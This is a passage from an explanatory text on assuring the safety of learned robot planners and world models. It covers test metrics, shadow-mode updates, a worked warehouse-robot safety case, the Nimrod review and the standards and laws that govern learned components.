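Testers should separately count the dangerous plans that the model classifies as safe and the safe plans that it classifies as dangerous. They should also record how often the search fails to propose a known safe plan, since even a system with a perfect model can't select a plan that the search hasn't proposed.

Wang and colleagues recommend setting the pass marks for updates in advance. A new version that passes should then run in shadow mode, computing actions without carrying them out. If it fails later, the developers should be able to restore the complete earlier system within a set time, including the monitor's thresholds and the backup controller. However, they found little direct evidence about re-certifying world models that keep changing.

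### Safety cases

Since no single test settles the matter, companies in several industries combine their evidence in a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. For a warehouse robot with a learned planner, the main claim might be that it hits a person at a dangerous speed at most once in $10^8$ hours. The argument could rest on four narrower claims:

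- The planner sends the robot dangerously close to a person at most once in 100,000 hours, as 300,000 failure-free hours support.
- A laser scanner stops the robot in at least 999 of 1,000 such cases, as 3,000 trials with dummies support.
- The planner and the scanner do not fail for the same reasons. They have separate sensors and power supplies, and testers have tried dark clothing, crouching people and reflective floors.
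- The first three claims remain true in service, because the company monitors failures, limits the robot to this warehouse and retests it after every update.

Reviewers can challenge each claim separately. They might ask whether the dummies moved like people, or whether anyone has changed the floor since the tests. The third claim is the hardest to support with numbers and the one the multiplication depends on.

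A safety case can also give false assurance if the people preparing it set out to confirm that a system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The review is a good reason to have independent assessors look for ways the argument could be wrong.

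### What standards and laws ask of learned components

The newer documents for vehicles, aircraft and AI in general call for arguments, data controls and monitoring, but none sets an accepted failure rate for a learned world model.

| Document | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, road vehicles | A search for hazards that arise without any fault, such as a camera system misreading a scene | Published as a standard in 2022 |
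| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the AI component, control of its training data, an argument that remaining errors are acceptable, and monitoring in use | Published in December 2024 as a specification, which ranks below a full standard |
| UL 4600, autonomous products | A safety case with independent assessment, and indicators that show whether its claims still hold in service | Voluntary standard, first published in 2020, third edition in 2023 |
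| Guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency | Evidence about data, training and performance within a stated operating range, and human oversight | Second concept paper in 2024, first regulatory proposal in November 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Risk management, suitable data, logs, human oversight, accuracy and robustness for high-risk systems | Law since August 2024, but the duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply |

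ISO 21448 suits a learned planner particularly well because many of the planner's failures, like the crash on the wet road, involve no broken part. Developers following the standard have to reduce both the known dangerous situations and the probability of encountering unknown ones. The second task raises the problem of rare events again.

The AI Act classes many safety components of regulated products as high-risk, but leaves the detailed requirements for cars and aircraft to the laws for those industries. Under the Act, a system that keeps learning doesn't need a new assessment for a change that the provider specified in advance and the original assessment covered. The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Before the device goes on sale, the manufacturer submits the planned updates and the tests they must pass. Arrangements like these would suit a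 planner that re-estimates a single braking parameter much better than one that retrains its whole world model every night.

For industrial control, IEC 61508 has long advised against using AI to correct faults in functions at SIL 2 or above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, discusses how conventional safety functions can supervise an AI component whose reliability nobody can establish. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint principles for AI in industrial control systems. They ask operators to keep people responsible for safety and to ensure the plant can run or shut down without the AI. They also advise against letting AI such as language models make safety decisions.
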